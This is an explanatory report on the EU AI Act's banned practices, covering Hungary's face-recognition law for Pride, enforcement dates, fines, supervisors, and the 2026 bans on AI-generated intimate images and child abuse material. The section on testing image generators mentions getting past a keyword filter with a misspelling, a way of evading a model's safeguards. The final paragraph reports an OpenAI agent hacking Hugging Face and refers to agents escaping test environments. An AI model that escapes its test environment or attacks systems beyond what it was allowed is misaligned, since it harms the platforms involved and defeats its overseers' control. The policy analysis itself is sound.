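Ireland and Denmark are partly exempt from three of the bans. Most of the bans rest on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, but those on police use of live identification, biometric categorisation and individual crime prediction rest on its power over data protection, as the Bundesnetzagentur explains. Treaty protocols give both countries opt-outs in police and criminal justice matters. The three bans therefore do not bind Denmark in that field, and they do not bind Ireland where it has stayed out of the underlying EU rules on police and judicial cooperation. The opt-outs concern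 use by the authorities, so selling banned crime-prediction software remains illegal in both countries.

### Hungary and the meaning of "real-time"

Critics who say the exceptions leave little of the ban intact rely largely on the data protection bodies' 2021 prediction that police would nearly always have enough suspects to justify continuous scanning. Defenders reply that the Act forbids general live surveillance and requires approval for each search. The Future of Privacy Forum also calls the three exceptions narrow. For live searches, the defenders' reading fits the text better, provided that judges take their task seriously. But Hungary's government disputed whether the ban applied at all, without relying on any of the three exceptions.

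On 18 March 2025 the Hungarian parliament, then controlled by Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party, changed three laws within 24 hours and without public consultation. The EDRi article *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* (2025) identifies them as the acts on assemblies, infractions and face recognition. The changes, which took effect on 15 April, let police ban events such as Budapest Pride for showing homosexuality or gender transition to minors. According to eucrim's *Hungary*, people who attended a banned event risked a fine of up to €500, and police could use face recognition on anyone suspected of a petty offence. This extended face recognition to infractions as minor as jaywalking.

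If the identification was live, it clearly breached Article 5. Attending a march is not an Annex II crime, and the penalty was a fine, far below a four-year sentence. AlgorithmWatch, a German research and campaign group, pointed out that prosecuting petty offences is not among the exceptions. *Hungary's Gay Pride surveillance would breach the EU's AI Act* (Zsiros, 2025) reports that Benifei, who had helped to lead Parliament's negotiations, also called the plan illegal. Hungary's minister for EU affairs, János Bóka, denied that there was a Pride ban.

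The Hungarian system compares a picture of a face with official photographs in a state register. Police can use such a system days after a march, or within minutes of photographing someone in the crowd. The European Center for Not-for-profit Law warned in *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* that police could film marchers, identify them "in real time" and investigate them on the spot. Under the Commission's test of whether the person has left the place, a match made during the march would usually count as live, but one made days later would not.

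The Commission left the point open. Just after the vote, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would not hesitate to act to uphold EU law, as heise online's *Pride parades* reported. A spokesperson later said that legality under the AI Act would depend on whether police used face recognition live or retrospectively, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. That is a fair reading of Article 5, but it makes the ban hard to enforce, because only the police know how quickly they process images. Retrospective use would not have breached Article 5, and the Act's duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply in 2025, but such use might still have breached data protection law and the right to peaceful assembly.

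Police banned the Budapest march that June, but 350,000 to 400,000 people came anyway, by the organisers' estimate (Czene, 2026, *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot*). In September police banned another march in Pécs, and ECNL called on the Commission to open infringement proceedings, which can lead to a member state being taken to court. The following year the Commission was still "assessing the reply" from Hungary, according to the news site TrueQueer.

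A court ruling and an election then changed the situation more than the AI Act had. In April 2026 the Court of Justice found that Hungary's restrictions on showing homosexuality to minors, on which the assembly ban relied, broke EU law. Orbán lost power after an election the same month. Mandiner's *Karácsony Gergely fellélegezhet, az NGO-k ünnepelnek* (2026) reported that prosecutors dropped charges over the banned marches in June, including those against Budapest's mayor. Police let that year's Pride go ahead.

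The new prime minister, Péter Magyar, said the government would amend the Pride law if civil or professional groups thought it necessary, according to RTL's *A Pride-törvény módosítását és az azonos neműek házasságát is megvitatná a kormány* (2026). Nine days later, six organisations asked it to do so. They also called for the repeal of the 2025 change to the face recognition act, followed by a public consultation on how serious an offence must be to justify the technology, according to HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026).

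On 13 October parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the anti-LGBT provisions from the child protection law, though human rights advocates still saw decisive gaps (Bayer, 2026, *Kurswechsel in Ungarn*). The change concerns what children may see (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026, *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation*). It probably leaves police with few grounds for banning another Pride. The power to use face recognition for any infraction is in a separate act, which was still in force when the six organisations made their appeal in June.

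## Enforcement and the new bans of 2026

When the Pride march took place in Budapest in June 2025, the ban on live face recognition had applied for almost five months, but the Act's rules on fines had not yet taken effect. Article 113, which contains the Act's timetable, set three different start dates for the bans, the penalties and the powers of investigation.

| Date | What began, or will begin, to apply |
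|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The eight original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | The rules on penalties, and the deadline for states to name their authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | The powers to supervise AI systems and investigate breaches |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans |
| 2 December 2027 | The main rules for high-risk systems in areas such as policing and hiring |

For the first six months after the bans took effect, anyone who wanted to enforce one had to go to court. For a year after that, the Act provided for fines, but its supervisory powers did not yet apply and many member states had not named the authorities that would use them.

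The high-risk rules were also due in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. A system that narrowly avoids a ban may therefore face few duties under the Act until December 2027. For example, police who search recorded footage do not yet need the approval that Article 26(10) will require, although they may need approval under national law.

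### The size of the fines

A company that breaches Article 5 faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*. The percentage is the higher figure for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €700 million.

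For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum fine is the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million can be fined at most €140,000. The Omnibus gave a similar concession to "small mid-caps", firms that have outgrown the small and medium category, but not for breaches of Article 5. A medium-sized firm with a turnover of €40 million therefore faces a maximum fine of €2.8 million for a banned practice, while a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million faces a maximum of €35 million, more than a third of its annual sales.

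These limits do not automatically apply to public bodies. Each member state decides to what extent they can be fined, so a police force that scans a crowd unlawfully may face no fine. The financial threat is weakest for the bans on state surveillance, which were the ones that most worried campaigners in 2021.

### Who investigates

Three kinds of authority share supervision. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole responsibility for AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group provides both. It also supervises AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine, which the Digital Services Act (DSA) defines as one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. National market surveillance authorities supervise most other systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers those of the EU's own institutions.

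The AI Office therefore supervises a chatbot sold by the company that trained its model, while a national authority supervises emotion-recognition software from an independent vendor. Under the Omnibus, national authorities also supervise some systems regardless of who built the model, including those that police and border agencies provide. An employer that uses a large developer's chatbot for a banned purpose answers to its national authority, even though the AI Office supervises the developer.

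The AI Office can demand documents and access to systems, enter and seal business premises, and make a company's promises legally binding. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover. A national authority that suspects a company under the Office's supervision can ask the Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will.

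It is less clear whether the supervisors have the staff to use these powers. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the Commission was facing criticism in October over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

National preparations were also late. According to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), the Commission listed contact points for only eight of the 27 member states in March 2026, seven months after the deadline. The April version of the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* still listed eight, three of them awaiting final national adoption.

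The list probably understated what states had done by the summer. Germany was missing from it in April, but by July the Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact* presented the regulator as Germany's contact point. Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, counted 41 market surveillance authorities in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway by 1 September, some of them absent from the Commission's lists. Bulgaria was the only EU state whose arrangements he classed as pending or undefined. His count covers bodies with a legal mandate and doesn't measure whether they have trained inspectors.

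### Complaints and court cases

Anyone who believes that a company or public body has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, even if they are not the victim. For example, an employee who suspects that her headset software is reading her mood would write to the national authority. For systems that the AI Office supervises, the Commission has opened an online complaint tool. Complainants must give their names, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, but people who work with the providers can use a separate whistleblower tool anonymously. Authorities must take complaints into account, but the Act does not promise the complainant a decision.

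People can also enforce the bans directly in national courts, because the Act is an EU regulation. The Commission's 2025 guidelines add that people can ask a judge for an interim injunction to stop a practice while the case continues. Since 27 July 2026, consumer organisations have also been able to bring collective actions under the Act.

Some bans are easier for private claimants to enforce in court than others. A job applicant may be able to prove from a company's own brochure that it analyses candidates' emotions. Someone who accuses a companion app of manipulation needs the company's data on how its messages affect spending, but cannot search the company's offices for it.

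### The first inspections

Denmark was early to inspect for banned practices. Its digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections, which covered telemarketing and other industries. Telemarketing is a sensible industry to inspect, given the ban on reading employees' emotions.

Denmark prepared for Article 5 before the rest of the Act. Its supplementary law deals only with the bans, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). Under the Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*, the agency oversees five of the original eight bans, including those on manipulation, social scoring and emotion recognition. The data protection authority oversees the bans on crime prediction and biometric categorisation.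 In August, Danes still had no national route for complaints under the Act's new transparency rules, B.T. reported in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026).

No confirmed fine under Article 5 was publicly known by early December 2026. The lack of fines was still weak evidence of whether companies were obeying the bans, because the Act's supervisory powers were only four months old and investigations usually take longer.

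### How the list grew

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025 to simplify the Act and delay parts of it, but included no new bans. Around the turn of the year, users of the social network X used its built-in chatbot, Grok, to turn ordinary photographs of women and some children into sexualised images, which spread publicly. The Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act in January 2026.

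Parliament and the Council added two bans to the Omnibus during their negotiations. They reached a provisional deal on 7 May and adopted the law on 8 July. The process took less than eight months from the proposal, compared with more than three years for the original list.

Point (ba) bans AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Point (bb) bans systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. It allows defences under national law, which can cover police investigations and safety testing.

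The ban in point (ba) does not cover all sexualised images. Recital 12 of the Omnibus excludes realistic pictures that leave a person partly undressed without revealing intimate parts or depicting explicit activity. Many Grok users had asked for pictures of women in bikinis, and such a picture of an adult would usually fall outside the ban, even if she found it humiliating. The ban also excludes cartoonish or physically impossible depictions of the body. Changing the background of an existing nude photograph does not count as manipulation, but exposing more of the body does.

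### Testing an image generator against the new bans

Both bans prohibit providers from marketing a system whose intended purpose is to produce the forbidden material. They also prohibit marketing a system if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

An app advertised as able to undress anyone in a photograph is banned for its purpose alone. Whether the ban covers a general image generator sold for editing holiday and product photographs depends on what happens when people misuse it.

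Before launch, the maker's testers upload pictures of clothed colleagues who have consented only to a safety test, and ask for nudes of them in various ways. If 30 of 100 attempts succeed, the outcome is clearly foreseeable and reproducible. If the testers succeed only after retraining the model on pornography, the result probably doesn't count, because the Act refers to what users can do without "significant technical modification".

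The maker adds a filter that rejects words such as "naked", but testers get round it with a misspelling. The filter is unlikely to be adequate, because under recital 12 providers should allow for foreseeable ways of evading their safeguards. The maker then adds a second model that checks each finished image and blocks nudity, and only one attempt in 10,000 now succeeds. That may well be enough, but a million attempts a month would still yield about 100 illegal images.

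The duty continues after launch. If users share a new trick on a forum and someone reports it, the provider must fix the problem. A provider that ignored such reports could break the law even if its system was legal when it went on sale.

Whether a deployer breaks the ban depends only on its purpose in using the system. An agency that uses the generator to make fake nudes of an actress breaks the ban, even if it had to bypass good safeguards. The agency would not break it by making furniture advertisements with a badly protected generator, even if the generator accidentally produced a nude.

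A teenager who uses AI at home to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph is probably not a deployer under the Act, because his use is purely personal, so criminal law has to cover his conduct. An EU directive requires member states to make publishing such images a crime by June 2027, at least where serious harm is likely.

### What counts as an adequate safeguard

The legality of most general image generators depends on whether their safeguards are "reasonable and adequate", which the Act does not define. Recital 12 gives partial guidance. It lists possible measures, such as cleaning training data, training a model to refuse, and filtering outputs. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood.

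A company can test for both before launch, so this threshold is easier to apply in advance than the "significant harm" threshold in the ban on manipulation. But there is no numerical limit, so the maker cannot know whether one success in 10,000 is low enough. The state of the art also advances, so safeguards that were adequate in December 2026 may be inadequate a year later.

Models that people can download are a harder case because the developer cannot recall copies or monitor how they are used, and a user may be able to remove a filter by deleting a few lines of code. Recital 12 says that corrective measures must be reasonable given how the developer released the system, including as open source. It does not say whether deleting a filter is a significant technical modification. If it is not, such a filter may give the developer little legal protection.

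The Commission published draft guidelines on 2 December 2026, the day the bans took effect, and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Providers must therefore comply with the bans for at least five weeks with only draft guidance, much as they did in February 2025.

The safeguards test also makes these bans similar to the rules for high-risk systems and unlike the original eight bans, which apply regardless of safeguards. But the simpler alternatives would have been worse. A ban on every system capable of producing such images could have removed many ordinary image generators from the market, while a ban limited to purpose-built apps would have missed general chatbots like Grok, whose misuse caused the scandal.

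On the day the bans began, the Commission also asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta what they are doing to stop "nudification" apps from spreading through their services, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. It sent these information requests under the DSA, which requires very large services to assess and reduce the risks they create. The requests are not findings of a breach. This approach is practical because the maker of an undressing app may be anonymous or outside Europe, but most of its customers still need an app store or a search engine to find it.

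### What the Commission considered adding

The Act requires the European Commission to review the list of bans every year. The Commission's first review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), appeared on 20 May, two weeks after negotiators agreed on the new bans. The Commission looked for practices that undermined EU values or fundamental rights, fell outside the existing bans, and were not adequately covered by other EU law.

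Most of the states the Commission consulted saw no need for changes. Slightly more than 10% of the 547 respondents to a public consultation proposed further bans, but the Commission counted everyone who left the question blank as satisfied with the list. It also examined 3,791 incidents from an OECD database, reported between January 2024 and May 2025. About a fifth either fell under Article 5 or seemed serious enough to compare with the practices it bans. The database draws mainly on press reports from around the world, so these figures are rough at best.

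The one potential gap the Commission found was AI that generates child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. The bans on manipulation and exploiting vulnerability did not cover it, because such systems do not manipulate the victims into doing anything. The incidents that pointed to the gap happened before June 2025, so the evidence was available months before the Commission proposed an Omnibus without the new bans.

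It decided only to monitor the other main candidates:

- **Emotion recognition in migration.** The Commission saw no evidence that the high-risk rules would fail to protect people.
- **Addictive design and companion chatbots.** It thought the existing bans on manipulation and exploitation could already cover the most harmful cases.
- **Scams.** These may also be illegal under the existing bans if they cause significant financial harm.
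- **Malware.** One state suggested banning AI intended to create or spread it, but the Commission considered other EU laws sufficient.

Its reasoning on migration is weak. The high-risk rules had not yet applied, so there could be no evidence of how well they worked, and the Omnibus has since postponed them to December 2027. Its general caution is easier to defend, because adding a ban requires a full legislative procedure and nobody had yet enforced the existing ones. The next review is due in 2026.

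In July 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Stan reported. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. These inquiries rest on the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, because Article 5 does not ban an AI agent from escaping its test environment. The chapter obliges developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, both of which are listed in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The maximum fine under that chapter is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company that loses control of an advanced model can therefore face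 a smaller fine than one that uses AI to read its employees' emotions, which Article 5 prohibits.
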